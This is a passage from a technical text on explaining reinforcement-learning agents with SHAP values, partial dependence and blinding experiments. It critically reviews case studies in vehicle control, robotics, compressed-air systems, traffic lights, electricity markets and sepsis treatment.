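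SHAP interaction values separate the shared part from the rest. For two variables, the interaction value is

$$\Phi_{12} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\emptyset)\bigr)$$

When the obstacle is on the left and the vehicle is driving forward, the SHAP interaction value is half of (1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5), or 0.25. Subtracting it from the SHAP value for the obstacle's side leaves a main effect of 0, which matches the flat partial dependence curve. With more variables, the bracketed term becomes a weighted average over coalitions of the other variables, and the main effect equals centred partial dependence as long as no interaction involves three or more variables.

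### Plots that answer different questions

Some apparent conflicts have nothing to do with interactions. The heater's indoor temperature has a SHAP value of +6 at 18 degrees, but its partial dependence curve slopes downwards. These results are consistent because the plus sign means that 18 degrees, which is colder than average, pushes the power up, not that power rises with temperature.

Importance rankings also lead people to confuse the size of an effect with its direction. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, trained agents to run the compressors in a factory's compressed-air system. They conclude from a SHAP value of 0.374 for pressure that pressure increases the compressors' output by that amount. The number seems to come from their bar plot of mean absolute SHAP values, in which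 case it doesn't show the direction of the effect. One would expect high pressure to lower the output, and a partial dependence plot showing this would not contradict the 0.374.

The two plots may also explain different outputs. Bezold and colleagues calculated SHAP values for the sum of all the compressors' settings, so a variable that only shifts load from one compressor to another would have SHAP values close to zero. A partial dependence plot for a single compressor could show a steep curve for the same variable. For a similar reason, a plot made by averaging Q-values and then choosing the action can differ from a SHAP plot of the action.

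Finally, both results depend on which states were recorded. The steering curve is flat only because driving forward and reversing are equally common in those states. If the vehicle drives forward in 90 per cent of them, partial dependence is 0.9 for an obstacle on the left and 0.1 for one on the right. When the obstacle is on the left and the vehicle is driving forward, the SHAP value of the obstacle's side rises to 0.45, and that of the driving direction falls to 0.05. The policy is the same, but reversing is now so rare that the obstacle's side alone nearly determines the steering.

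### How much attribution methods disagree in practice

Permutation importance, another attribution method, shuffles one variable across the recorded states and measures how much the output or the performance changes. Shuffling the obstacle's side would reverse half of the vehicle's decisions, so the side would matter under this method, as it does under SHAP. LIME fits a regression that gives more weight to altered states close to the original. Its coefficient for the side could be anything from 0, if all four cases have equal weight, to 1, if the case in which both variables differ from the original has zero weight.

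Bezold and colleagues compared SHAP with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each input. They averaged absolute gradients over 800 randomly generated states and absolute SHAP values over 120. The rankings mostly agreed, with pressure first and the nearest demand forecast second. With three compressors and three forecasts, however, SHAP ranked one compressor's current level above the nearest forecast, while gradients reversed that order.

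Other tests by Bezold and colleagues suggest a possible reason for the disagreement. When they swept the forecast from zero to far above capacity, the output of the agents with three compressors jumped at certain thresholds, apparently where the agent brings in another compressor. The gradient is close to zero on the flat stretch before a jump, whereas SHAP compares states on both sides of the jump. Both methods queried the network on random states, some of which the plant may never reach, so their overall agreement is weaker evidence for what drives the policy than the "robust evidence" Bezold and colleagues claim.

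*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI* (Fischer, Hüsener and colleagues, 2024) explains a scheduling agent with DeepSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for neural networks, and with a method that multiplies each input's gradient by its value. One of the agent's inputs is 1 if the factory has just made product 5 and 0 otherwise. When this input is 0, the gradient method always gives it an attribution of zero, but DeepSHAP compares the 0 with the background and can still give it a nonzero attribution.

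*XRL-Bench* scored seven explanation methods on trained agents, and their ranking depended on the test. For CartPole, one test set each method's top-ranked variables to zero and measured how often the agent still chose the same action. Lower scores are better, and TabularSHAP scored 0.134 against LIME's 0.613, the worst of the seven. Another test added slight noise to the top variables and measured the change in output. Higher scores are better on this test, and LIME scored 0.646 against TabularSHAP's 0.452. LIME is designed to describe small changes, so its better result in the second test is unsurprising. TabularSHAP is also at a disadvantage there because it explains a set of decision trees trained to imitate the agent.

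Work on predictive models shows more clearly how far rankings diverge. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important variables, but the rank correlation among those eight was only 0.43. LIME's top variable ranked eleventh under SHAP. The study warns against averaging the two rankings, because the result depends on how one normalises the scores and isn't a consensus. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports that SHAP and LIME mostly identified the top variables correctly but did not always get the direction of change right. The two methods thus seem to agree more easily on which variables matter than on their order or direction.

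### What the impossibility results cover

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP values can be no better than random guessing for some common questions. They consider someone who sees only the attributions for one input and wants to know how the model behaves nearby, e.g., whether the output would rise or fall if one variable increased. The result covers every method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including SHAP. Completeness is another name for the efficiency axiom. Linearity, in their definition, means that in an additive model each variable's attribution depends only on that variable's own effect.

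The formula for additive policies, in which a SHAP value is $g_i(x_i)$ minus the average of $g_i$, shows how the proof can work. Suppose a fault makes the heater policy also run at full power above 25 degrees. If the background contains enough hot states, the average power rises above the power at 18 degrees, and the SHAP value of the indoor temperature turns negative, even though the policy hasn't changed near 18 degrees. Changes far from a state can therefore produce almost any SHAP value without affecting the slope at that state.

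A feature can have a SHAP value of zero and still affect the agent's action. Suppose a vehicle brakes with a force of 1 when the obstacle is on the left and the vehicle is moving forward, with a force of 3 when the obstacle is on the right and the vehicle is reversing, and otherwise not at all. The average force over the four cases is 1. When the obstacle is on the left and the vehicle is moving forward, both features have SHAP values of zero, but moving the obstacle to the right would release the brakes.

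The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the variable must vary continuously around the state, with some background values outside that range. Second, the class of models must be rich enough to combine any local behaviour with many different behaviours elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size with the common ReLU activation meet the second assumption, so the theorem usually applies to a policy network that reads continuous sensors. It does not apply to a linear policy or to a small table with two or three values per variable.

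"No better than guessing" describes the worst case among all the models in the class, and policies aren't trained to defeat SHAP, so the theorem matters less in practice. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average across models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. None of these involved a reinforcement-learning agent.

SHAP values for more inputs don't necessarily tell a reader more about a model's predictions elsewhere. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone would have allowed. They proved that no finite number of SHAP explanations is informative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even additive ones. A deep enough tree can match all the given SHAP values and still make any predictions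 on a finite sample of other inputs. SHAP values become informative if the reader knows a limit on the tree's depth.

Their SHAP theorem concerns trees, so it doesn't directly cover neural network policies. They also proved that SHAP is informative for functions on a fixed grid if every combination of values can occur, which is encouraging for agents with small tables. They still consider such explanations useful for exploration and debugging. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when variables are correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

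Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to ICE curves, because they aren't attributions. ICE curves are close to what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, which is querying the model repeatedly. The direct way to find out what the agent would do with the obstacle on the other side is to move the obstacle and run the policy.

### What to do with two conflicting plots

Someone faced with a SHAP plot and a partial dependence plot that seem to conflict can proceed as follows:

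1. Check that both plots explain the same trained agent and the same output, on the same scale and with the same recorded states. A retrained agent may differ even if it performs equally well. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), 76.8 per cent of pairs of models with equivalent predictions differed in at least one of their top three SHAP variables.
2. Average the signed SHAP values at each value of the variable, or within narrow intervals, and draw the result over the centred partial dependence curve. With independent variables and the marginal treatment, the two should coincide. If they don't, repeat the calculation with more coalitions and background states. A gap that persists points to correlated variables or a mistake in the code. It helps to test the code on a linear policy first, where the correct SHAP values are known.
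3. If the averages coincide, look at the vertical spread of the SHAP values and plot the ICE curves. If the ICE curves aren't parallel, the average hides an interaction.
4. Colour the SHAP values by each of the other variables to find the one responsible, and confirm it with two-variable partial dependence. Then draw a separate curve for each of its values, such as one for driving forward and one for reversing.
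5. To explain a single decision, change the variable in that state and run the policy again. If the state consists of a few discrete variables, an exact search can find the changes that would alter the action, as *STACHE* (2025) does. For continuous variables, sweep the value over its plausible range, and repeat the sweep in similar states. Günther and colleagues plot the largest and smallest change in output across such states as an envelope around the curve. If the envelope is wide, one curve can't stand for all of these states.

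## Case studies in control, markets and medicine

In most published case studies, researchers train one agent, compute its SHAP values and compare the plots with what an expert would expect. Few then change an input or retrain the agent to test their interpretation. Details of the set-up sometimes explain a SHAP value better than the researchers' interpretation does.

### A car that follows speed limits

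In 2021, Liessner and colleagues explained an agent that drives a simulated car along a single-lane road with changing speed limits. The agent observes seven variables: the car's speed, its acceleration in the previous step, the current limit, the next two limits and the distances to them, up to 150 metres ahead. Its action is a number between −1 (full braking) and 1 (full acceleration). The reward penalises slow driving, speeding, energy use and abrupt changes in acceleration. The researchers trained the agent with DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), an algorithm that trains one network to choose a continuous action and another to estimate its Q-value. They apparently used DeepSHAP to explain the action.

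They took the states from a new test route because random inputs could produce combinations of values that the agent had not been trained on. Their RL-SHAP diagram has a panel for each variable, with position along the route on the horizontal axis. Each panel has a curve showing the variable's value, coloured by its SHAP value. Red means that the variable pushes the action up, blue that it pushes it down, and grey that it has little effect.

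At 270 metres, shortly after the speed limit had risen to 33.3 metres per second (120 km/h), the agent accelerated fully. The base value was 0.08 and the action 1.0, so the SHAP values had to add up to 0.92. The current speed limit had a value of 1.45, and the other six variables together came to −0.53. Liessner and colleagues conclude that the agent accelerated mainly because of the high limit. Elsewhere on the route, low speeds raised the action and high speeds lowered it. The previous acceleration also raised the action when the car was already accelerating, which the researchers attribute to the penalty for abrupt changes.

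The researchers infer from the mostly grey panels for the second upcoming limit and its distance that this information matters less to the agent. The test route can't support that conclusion, because no two changes of limit were within 150 metres of each other and the distance to the second one therefore stayed at its maximum throughout. If the background data came from the same route, as their description suggests, this constant distance would have a SHAP value of zero however the network used it. The second limit always equalled the first, so how SHAP divides credit between them depends on combinations of values that never occurred on the route.

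Liessner and colleagues judged the diagram using domain knowledge and didn't alter the inputs or the agent. They do say that a very high speed pushing the acceleration up would have worried them.

### A robot that may have memorised its room

Remman and Lekkas (2024), two of the researchers behind the lever robot, later explained an agent with far more inputs. *Using Shapley Additive Explanations to Explain a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes a small wheeled robot trained to reach random goals in a simulated room with four walls and four columns. The robot always starts in the middle of the room. It observes 180 distances from a LiDAR sensor, which scans its surroundings with a laser, plus the distance and direction of the goal. Its two actions set the forward speed and turning speed.

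The learning algorithm was Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which encourages an agent to keep its actions somewhat random during training. Remman and Lekkas used DeepSHAP to explain the mean of each action. DeepSHAP produced about 14.5 explanations per second, compared with 0.44 for KernelSHAP, so they could colour the laser readings by SHAP value while the robot drove.

Many of the explanations made sense. As the robot drove between two columns, most readings from each column pushed it to turn away from that column. When the goal was behind the robot, a column straight ahead lowered its forward speed.

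The SHAP values for readings from the distant walls were harder to interpret. They looked noisy, and many were large at the first step of every episode, with no visible pattern. Remman and Lekkas suspect that the agent has overfitted by memorising the only room it trained in, and that it uses the walls to recognise where it is. They argue that if it used the laser to avoid obstacles, the nearest obstacles would consistently have the largest SHAP values.

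This is plausible, but the explanation method could have produced the same noise. Neighbouring readings on a wall carry almost the same information, and DeepSHAP treats them as independent. Credit may therefore be split among them as arbitrarily as it was between the battery's price and charge. The recurring pattern at the first step is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the robot starts every episode in the same place. Its laser readings are nearly identical each time, so similar SHAP values are to be expected. Remman and Lekkas didn't try the agent in a second room.

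To make the display easier to read, they grouped nearby laser points into clusters and coloured each cluster by its average SHAP value. They acknowledge that this could hide some of the complexity of the agent's decisions. Averaging also understates the influence of large objects. Suppose a wall has 60 readings with a SHAP value of 0.01 each, and a column has five with 0.04 each. The wall adds 0.6 to the action and the column only 0.2, yet the column's average is four times as high. Summing the values in each cluster would avoid this.

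### Compressors, and the shortage of partial dependence plots

Bezold and colleagues did more to check their interpretation. Their compressed-air agent observes the tank pressure, the current level of every compressor, and the forecast demand for up to five steps of five seconds each, then sets a new level for each compressor. They trained it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one update. On a representative day in a simulation based on factory data, the agent used about 4 per cent less energy than the factory's existing controller.

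They plotted SHAP values against pressure and forecast demand for an agent with three compressors. Low pressure and a high forecast raised the total output, while high pressure lowered it. They also tested the policy directly with the forecast sweeps described earlier, at five fixed pressures between 7.9 and 8.3 bar. At the lower pressures, output rose with the forecast, as the SHAP values suggested.

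Each sweep is in effect an ICE curve for a state that the researchers chose by hand. Averaging such curves over recorded states would give a partial dependence plot, but they didn't do this, and hardly anyone else has for a policy. Saulières's survey of more than 250 papers up to 2024 describes a partial dependence plot that Kotevska and colleagues drew for a heating and cooling agent. Examples of partial dependence plots, ICE curves or accumulated local effects from 2025 and 2026 are very hard to find. The evidence from case studies is therefore almost entirely about SHAP.

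The sweeps and the SHAP values may share a weakness. The policy network includes an LSTM, which carries information from one step to the next, so the agent's action can depend on what happened earlier. Bezold and colleagues treat the policy as a function of the current state and don't specify what the LSTM's memory contained when they queried the network. The memory was probably blank, because an isolated test state has no history, but in operation it is blank only at the start of a run.

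Bezold and colleagues also computed SHAP values for an agent after only five training iterations. One compressor's current level ranked first, above pressure and the forecast. They consider this ranking incorrect and conclude that attributions are meaningful only once an agent has learned plausible control. But the barely trained agent may really respond most strongly to that compressor's level. In that case, the SHAP values correctly describe a bad policy, which is useful for debugging. The comparison shows that the ranking changes with training, so it isn't simply a product of the physical system or the variable names.

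### Traffic lights and a blockage outside sensor range

Traffic light control was among the first applications of SHAP to reinforcement-learning agents. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (2022) covers several early studies, including one by Rizzo and colleagues from 2019. According to Liessner and colleagues, that study left the problems of overfitting and unintuitive explanations unresolved.

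In *SPOTting the Future*, Gozlan and Goldman (2026) used SHAP mainly to show what it leaves out. They trained an agent with PPO to control the traffic lights at a simulated four-way junction. The agent observes 21 numbers: the current phase of the lights, whether the minimum green time has passed, and the density and queue in each of eight lanes. Every five seconds it chooses one of four phases, and its reward is the reduction in total waiting time.

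Ten minutes into a run, Gozlan and Goldman placed a stationary vehicle on the northbound lane, upstream of the sensors, and left it there for ten minutes. A queue built up behind it, but the agent's inputs continued to show light traffic. For a decision ten seconds after the blockage began, the SHAP values made the agent's choice look reasonable. (The main text doesn't name the SHAP variant or the exact output.)

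SHAP didn't detect the congestion because the hidden queue wasn't among the inputs. The queue therefore couldn't have influenced the decision, and an attribution to it would have been wrong. Gozlan and Goldman describe the missed congestion as a failure of SHAP, but it seems fairer to call it a limit on what SHAP measures. The danger is that an operator takes a sensible-looking explanation as evidence that the decision itself was good.

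Their alternative, SPOT, samples actions from the policy and simulates their results up to three decisions ahead. For the same decision, it recommended that the operator override the agent and choose another phase. It's not clear that the blockage was the reason, because the vehicle had been there for only ten seconds, three decisions cover only another 15 seconds, and the study reports no matching run without the vehicle. SPOT's simulator also presumably contained the stationary vehicle, whereas at a real junction someone would first have to know about the blockage and add it to the simulation.

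### Bidding in an electricity market

The power-plant agent in the ASSUME tutorial shows that a SHAP ranking can mean little if the training data are narrow. Its 38 input variables are hourly forecasts of price and residual load (demand minus renewable generation) for the next 12 hours, hourly prices for the past 12 hours, the plant's previous output and its marginal cost. The agent is trained with a multi-agent version of TD3, a refinement of DDPG, and the tutorial uses KernelSHAP to explain its two bid prices.

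The tutorial gives the agent market power by making its plant five times as large as a typical one and removing many of its competitors. In the first nine hours of the simulated day, the market price rises to almost €100 per megawatt-hour, the highest bid the agent may make, whereas it stayed below €50 in an earlier version of the scenario. This comparison is better evidence of the agent's effect on the market than the SHAP plots are, although removing competitors must account for part of the increase.

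The top-ranked price forecast, the one for seven hours ahead, raises one bid and lowers the other. The tutorial offers a speculative economic explanation, but the agent may instead be using the forecast to identify the time of day. The simulation covers a single day, which the agent repeats 15 times, so the record contains at most 360 hourly states. If the forecasts are the same in every repetition, each hour has its own fixed set, and the network could identify the hour from any one forecast. The agent might then have learned to bid differently at different hours without learning anything about prices seven hours ahead.

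The tutorial also gives two reasons to treat the ranking with caution. With longer training, the price forecast for the next hour becomes important for both bids. The written description also matches the plots only if the user keeps the same random seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices. With another seed, the same code can produce an agent with a different explanation.

### Treatment policies learned from patient records

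Researchers can't let an untested agent experiment on patients, so they use offline reinforcement learning, which trains a treatment policy on hospital records of clinicians' decisions and what happened to the patients afterwards. An analyst can still apply SHAP and partial dependence to such a policy by feeding any patient's data into the network and recording the recommended dose, but there are no rollouts to explain because the policy hasn't treated any patients.

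The recorded states come from patients whose treatment was chosen by clinicians. A policy that prescribed fewer steroids would lead to different blood sugar levels the next day, and so to different states. The background data, the base value and the correlations between variables therefore reflect clinical practice, and nobody knows how often the new policy would reach each state. Researchers also cannot measure the policy's return directly or test the agent by blinding, which means running it without one of its variables.

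Researchers instead estimate from the records how well a policy would have done. In a 2025 study of more than 14,000 patients with septic shock, a policy for the timing of the drug vasopressin had a projected odds ratio for death of 0.81. *ABC'S of AI*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, uses this study to explain how to read such results. It defines the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away an association. In the guide's example, the E-value is 1.46, so a factor that made both the treatment and the outcome about one and a half times as likely would be enough. A clinician's impression of how ill a patient looks could be such a factor, and SHAP can't reveal it if it isn't in the records.

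In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared SHAP values for a learned policy with those for clinicians' decisions. Glucocorticoids are steroids that dampen inflammation, and their use in sepsis is controversial. The researchers trained the policy on 3,070 intensive-care patients from one database and evaluated it on 372 from another. The policy chooses a dose each day for up to a week, using 17 variables that include age, heart rate, blood pressure and a score for organ failure. The options are doses from 0 to 400 mg in steps of 50, or anything above 400 mg. The algorithm, conservative Q-learning, lowers the Q-values of actions that are rare in the records, because there is little evidence about their effects.

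The learned policy prescribed steroids less often than the clinicians did. On the first day, it would have treated 55 per cent of patients in the first database, where clinicians treated 63 per cent, and 22 per cent in the second, where clinicians treated 47 per cent. Gender, heart rate, systolic blood pressure and respiratory rate were the most influential variables for both the policy and the clinicians. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy uses information that clinicians would recognise, but they stress that SHAP doesn't establish causes.

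The agreement is weaker support than it looks because conservative Q-learning favours the doses clinicians gave. A policy trained this way should resemble the clinicians to some degree, and so should its SHAP values. It's also unclear what the clinicians' SHAP values explain. SHAP needs a function that can be evaluated on altered inputs, so someone must have fitted a model that predicts clinicians' doses from the patient's state. The main text doesn't describe that model or name the SHAP variant, and the plots are in the supplement.

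Gender is the most surprising of the four variables. Zhang and colleagues list it among "fundamental physiological indicators" but don't explain why it should influence a steroid dose so strongly. Its influence may reflect a real pattern in the records or an artefact of scaling. A variable coded as 0 or 1 is always at one extreme, whereas a heart rate rescaled to the same range stays near the middle for most patients. If the network received its inputs in this form, gender could have large SHAP values even with random weights. Their discussion of the SHAP results also mentions earlier steroid treatment, which isn't among the 17 variables they list. Either the list is incomplete or that part of the interpretation doesn't describe this policy.

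The estimated benefit is also doubtful because the estimated returns are higher than the stated rewards allow. The main reward is +1 if the patient survives and −1 if the patient dies, so no return can exceed 1. In the first database 38.6 per cent of the patients died, so the clinicians' average should be about 0.23, but Zhang and colleagues estimate 1.84 for the clinicians and 1.94 for the learned policy. They also tried a reward with small daily bonuses for improvement, but even the maximum bonus of 0.15 on all seven days would raise the clinicians' average to only about 1.3. Either the researchers scaled the rewards without mentioning it, or the estimates are much too high. If the agent acted in a simulator, they could check the estimates with a few hundred runs.

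### SHAP values that belong to another model

Some medical papers contain both a reinforcement-learning policy and SHAP values, but the SHAP values explain something other than the policy. In *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, for example, Li, Liu and Kang (2026) studied 1,181 patients who took herbal medicine to prevent flare-ups of ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. They first built models to predict whether a patient would relapse within 52 weeks, then derived a policy that recommends reduced, standard or intensified herbal treatment at each visit.

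All the SHAP values concern the prediction of relapse. Medication adherence ranked first, with a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.699, followed by fecal calprotectin, a marker of gut inflammation, at 0.358. These values don't show what drives the recommended treatment, because the policy has its own six inputs and a different output. They may not describe the selected relapse model either, since that model is a logistic regression and the researchers report using nonlinear models for attribution.

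The inputs reveal the mix-up between the relapse model and the policy. They include the dose of one herb, Coptidis Rhizoma, which ranks fourth in the SHAP table. A model that predicts relapse can take the current treatment as an input, but a policy has to choose that treatment. The units also point to the relapse model, since the SHAP plot for calprotectin shows the log-odds of relapse rather than a dose or the probability of an action.

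Li and colleagues divided the patients into ten groups by calprotectin level to show how the policy's recommendations vary with it. The share of patients for whom the policy recommended intensifying treatment rose from 42.7 per cent in the lowest group to 98.6 per cent in the highest. This comparison is not a partial dependence plot, which would require changing the calprotectin level alone. Patients with high calprotectin also tend to have other signs of inflammation, which the policy observes too.

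The researchers write that the rise mirrors the SHAP plot for relapse. The rise is to be expected, because they designed the policy's objective to penalise intensive treatment in patients whose disease is quiet. A similar trend in two models is not evidence that the SHAP values of one explain the other.

### From a suspicious input to a test

Researchers in these studies mostly accepted SHAP values that matched their expectations. When the values looked odd, they tended to suspect the agent rather than SHAP, proposing that the robot had overfitted, the compressor agent had barely trained, and the bidding agent had learned little. Any of these diagnoses may be right, but if researchers credit SHAP for sensible plots and attribute strange ones to the agent, no plot can be evidence against SHAP. Agreement with expectations is also a weak test, as the swapped coordinates in the Taxi task showed.

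Case studies are more useful as a source of hypotheses. An input that has a large SHAP value for no obvious reason, or a small one where experts expect a large one, is a good place to start looking for a fault. Most of the puzzles in these studies have a fairly cheap test:

| Agent | Puzzling result | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Car | The second upcoming speed limit seems to have little effect | Drive a route on which two limits change within 150 metres |
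| Robot | Distant walls have large SHAP values | Move the walls and columns, then compare how often the robot reaches its goal |
| Compressors | The fixed-speed compressor's level tends to lower the total output when that compressor is off | Change only this input and record the output |
| Power plant | The price forecast for seven hours ahead ranks first | Change only this forecast, then retrain on many different days and with other random seeds |
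| Steroid policy | Gender is among the most influential variables | Switch the recorded gender of every patient and count how many recommended doses change |

The first two tests need only a simulator and the trained agent. The test for the steroid policy can be run without patients, because the network also returns doses for altered records. It would show how much gender affects the recommendations. A prospective trial, which Zhang and colleagues also call for, would be needed to find out whether those recommendations help patients.

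## Experiments that test the attributions

A SHAP value can look sensible and still be wrong, so a test must compare it with something else. In 2024, Engelhardt and colleagues used their lunar lander and five simulated robots to check how much SHAP values change with less background data, and whether hiding a variable from a trained agent lowers its return more when SHAP ranks that variable as important. Later researchers have compared estimated Shapley values with exact ones and checked whether explanations predict what an agent does after someone edits its state.

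### How much background data SHAP needs

Engelhardt and colleagues computed SHAP values for the same 1,000 states using backgrounds of 1, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 states, and repeated each run five times. They compared the results with reference SHAP values computed using a background of 1,000 states. They divided each motor's SHAP values by the standard deviation of its actions, then calculated the root mean squared difference from the reference over all variables and motors.

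With random sampling, the error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of background states, the usual rate for an average of independent draws. Four times as many states halve the error. For the lander, the fitted curves were

$$0.53\,N_b^{-0.53}\ \text{(sampling)} \qquad 0.54\,N_b^{-0.83}\ \text{(clustering)}$$

where $N_b$ is the number of background states. At 100 states, the curves give errors of about 0.046 and 0.012. The exponents for all six tasks were:

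| Task | State variables | Action dimensions | Exponent, sampling | Exponent, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 8 | 2 | −0.53 | −0.83 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | −0.60 | −0.97 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | −0.51 | −0.71 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | −0.47 | −0.64 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | −0.49 | −0.57 |
| Ant | 27 | 8 | −0.44 | −0.43 |

Engelhardt and colleagues recommend clustering, which took seconds or minutes, while computing the SHAP values could take hours. But its advantage over sampling shrinks as the number of variables grows. In Ant, the four-legged robot, clustering gives about half the error of sampling, but the error falls no faster. Similar states are probably harder to group when they can differ in 27 variables.

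They consider an error tolerable if it is well below the standard deviation of the SHAP values. By this criterion, which seems lenient, five background states were enough in every task. With five random states, the lander's curve shows an error of about 0.23, while the importance scores of its variables, on the same scale, all lie between 0 and 0.5. Such an error could easily reorder the variables in the middle of a ranking. A hundred cluster centres would be a safer choice.

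The experiment measures only precision, because the reference values also come from KernelSHAP. Both sets of values therefore use the same kind of composite states and contain any error those states cause.

### Hiding one variable at a time

For the second experiment, Engelhardt and colleagues used the importance score described earlier, which combines a variable's SHAP values for all the motors:

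$$\mathrm{FI}_j = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{i=1}^{A}\frac{1}{\sigma(a_i)}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\phi^{(n)}_{j,a_i}\bigr|\right)$$

where $A$ is the number of action dimensions, $N$ the number of explained states and $\sigma(a_i)$ the standard deviation of action $i$. The inner bracket is the mean absolute SHAP value of variable $j$ for one action. Suppose it is 0.4 for a motor whose actions have a standard deviation of 0.8, and 0.05 for a motor with a standard deviation of 0.5. The scores are 0.5 and 0.1, so the variable's importance is 0.3. Every motor has the same weight in this average, even if the robot depends on one of them to stay upright.

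They then hid one variable at a time from each agent, replacing it with its average over the explained states, and ran 100 episodes. If SHAP importance reflects what the agent needs, hiding a more important variable should lower the return more, so importance and return should be negatively correlated.

| Task | Correlation | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | −0.909 | 83% |
| LunarLander | −0.829 | 69% |
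| Walker2d | −0.687 | 47% |
| Ant | −0.557 | 31% |
| HalfCheetah | −0.530 | 28% |
| Hopper | −0.036 | 0.1% |

The expected relation appears in every task except Hopper. The two strongest correlations are each calculated from only eight variables, apparently from a single trained agent per task. For the lander, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.97 to −0.30. The direction of the relation is therefore fairly certain, but the interval is too wide to rank the tasks reliably by strength of correlation.

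Some variables with low importance still caused large losses. Engelhardt and colleagues watched recordings of these cases, and in all of them the robot failed catastrophically. It either fell over (the ant, for instance, landed on its back) or left the simulator's healthy range of states, which ended the episode. A small correction that prevents a fall hardly changes the action, so it adds little to a mean absolute SHAP value, but without it the robot loses all the reward it would have received afterwards.

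A weak correlation doesn't show that the SHAP values are wrong about the action, because the experiment compares an explanation of actions with a measurement of return. A feature's effect on the action can differ from its effect on the return, as the tic-tac-toe and road-sign examples showed. Engelhardt and colleagues mention using the episode's return as the payoff instead, but leave this to future work because of the computation it requires.

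### Retraining the Hopper

Hopper is a one-legged robot with 11 state variables. Its agent normally earned a return of about 3,660, and hiding any one variable cut the return drastically and by almost the same amount. Because the drops were so similar, no importance ranking could have correlated well with the return.

To find out whether the task requires each variable or the original agent had only learned to rely on it, Engelhardt and colleagues trained a new agent for each variable, with that variable set to zero throughout training and testing. Most of the new agents earned around 3,000 or more, except those without the angle of the thigh, the angle of the torso or the angular velocity of the foot. The original agent thus relied on every variable, although an agent can learn to hop fairly well without most of them.

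The new agents' returns correlated at only 0.205 with the original agent's SHAP importance. Engelhardt and colleagues point out that nobody should expect a strong correlation, since a new agent can learn to get the same information from other variables. Retraining helps an engineer decide which sensors to install but doesn't show which inputs drive an existing agent.

Retraining an agent without a variable does not always restore its return. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that HalfCheetah agents earned around 2,000 instead of 12,000 without the angle of the front tip, but only about 10 per cent less without the angle of the back shin. Without the tip angle, agents with a memory of earlier steps did far better than those without one, presumably because they could infer the angle from recent movements. So whether an agent needs a variable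 depends partly on the kind of agent.

### Averages and combinations

When a variable is hidden from an agent, the average return can be a value that individual episodes rarely produce. When Engelhardt and colleagues hid the angle of the front tip from the Swimmer agent, some episodes went very well and others very badly. To swim, the robot has to move its rear rotor to the side opposite the front tip. The agent still observed the tip's angular velocity, but this is zero at both ends of a stroke, so it doesn't indicate which side the tip is on. If the agent happened to move the rotor to the correct side, it swam well, and if not, it came to a standstill. Hiding the other variables gave fairly consistent returns, a difference that is visible only when individual episodes are plotted.

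Blinding an agent to one variable at a time can also miss variables that substitute for each other. Engelhardt and colleagues found that hiding several variables together often led to a complete breakdown, even when hiding each one alone was nearly harmless. Suppose a robot has two bumper sensors that always fire together, in 1 per cent of the recorded states. One policy stops the robot if either sensor fires, and another stops it only if both do. The output to explain is the probability of stopping, and blinding fixes a sensor's reading at "no contact", which is close to its average.

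| | Stops if either fires | Stops only if both fire |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP value of each sensor at contact | +0.495 | +0.495 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value of each sensor | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Result of hiding one sensor | robot still stops | robot crashes |
| Result of hiding both sensors | robot crashes | robot crashes |

The two policies have identical SHAP values, but hiding one sensor is harmless for the first and disastrous for the second. The mean absolute values are also tiny because contact is rare, even though the robot needs the information.

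Engelhardt and colleagues suspect that SHAP's "inability to handle interactions" explains the weak correlations. SHAP does include interactions, but it divides them equally among the variables, so an importance score doesn't show whether one variable can replace another. The table suggests that this is a more exact explanation of the weak correlations.

### Is blinding a fair test?

If the Hopper's torso angle stays at its average while the torso's angular velocity keeps changing, the network receives combinations of inputs that no real movement produces. The Hopper may then fall because the network reacts badly to these unfamiliar inputs rather than because of the missing information. Results from the retrained Hopper agents suggest this, since most of them performed well when the input was constant from the start of training.

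*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful only if it predicts the effect of changing the inputs and if training prepared the model for such changes. By this definition, hiding inputs from an agent that wasn't trained with inputs missing isn't a valid test. That standard seems too strict for some purposes. An engineer who wants to know what happens when a sensor freezes should freeze the sensor, because the effect of the agent's unfamiliarity with that situation is part of what the engineer needs to measure.

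The objection is stronger when the goal is to find out what information the agent uses. It also applies to KernelSHAP, which runs the network on composite states. Some of the agreement between SHAP importance and blinding may therefore come from this shared weakness. If unusual combinations of values change the network's output sharply, the same variable can have large SHAP values and low returns when blinded.

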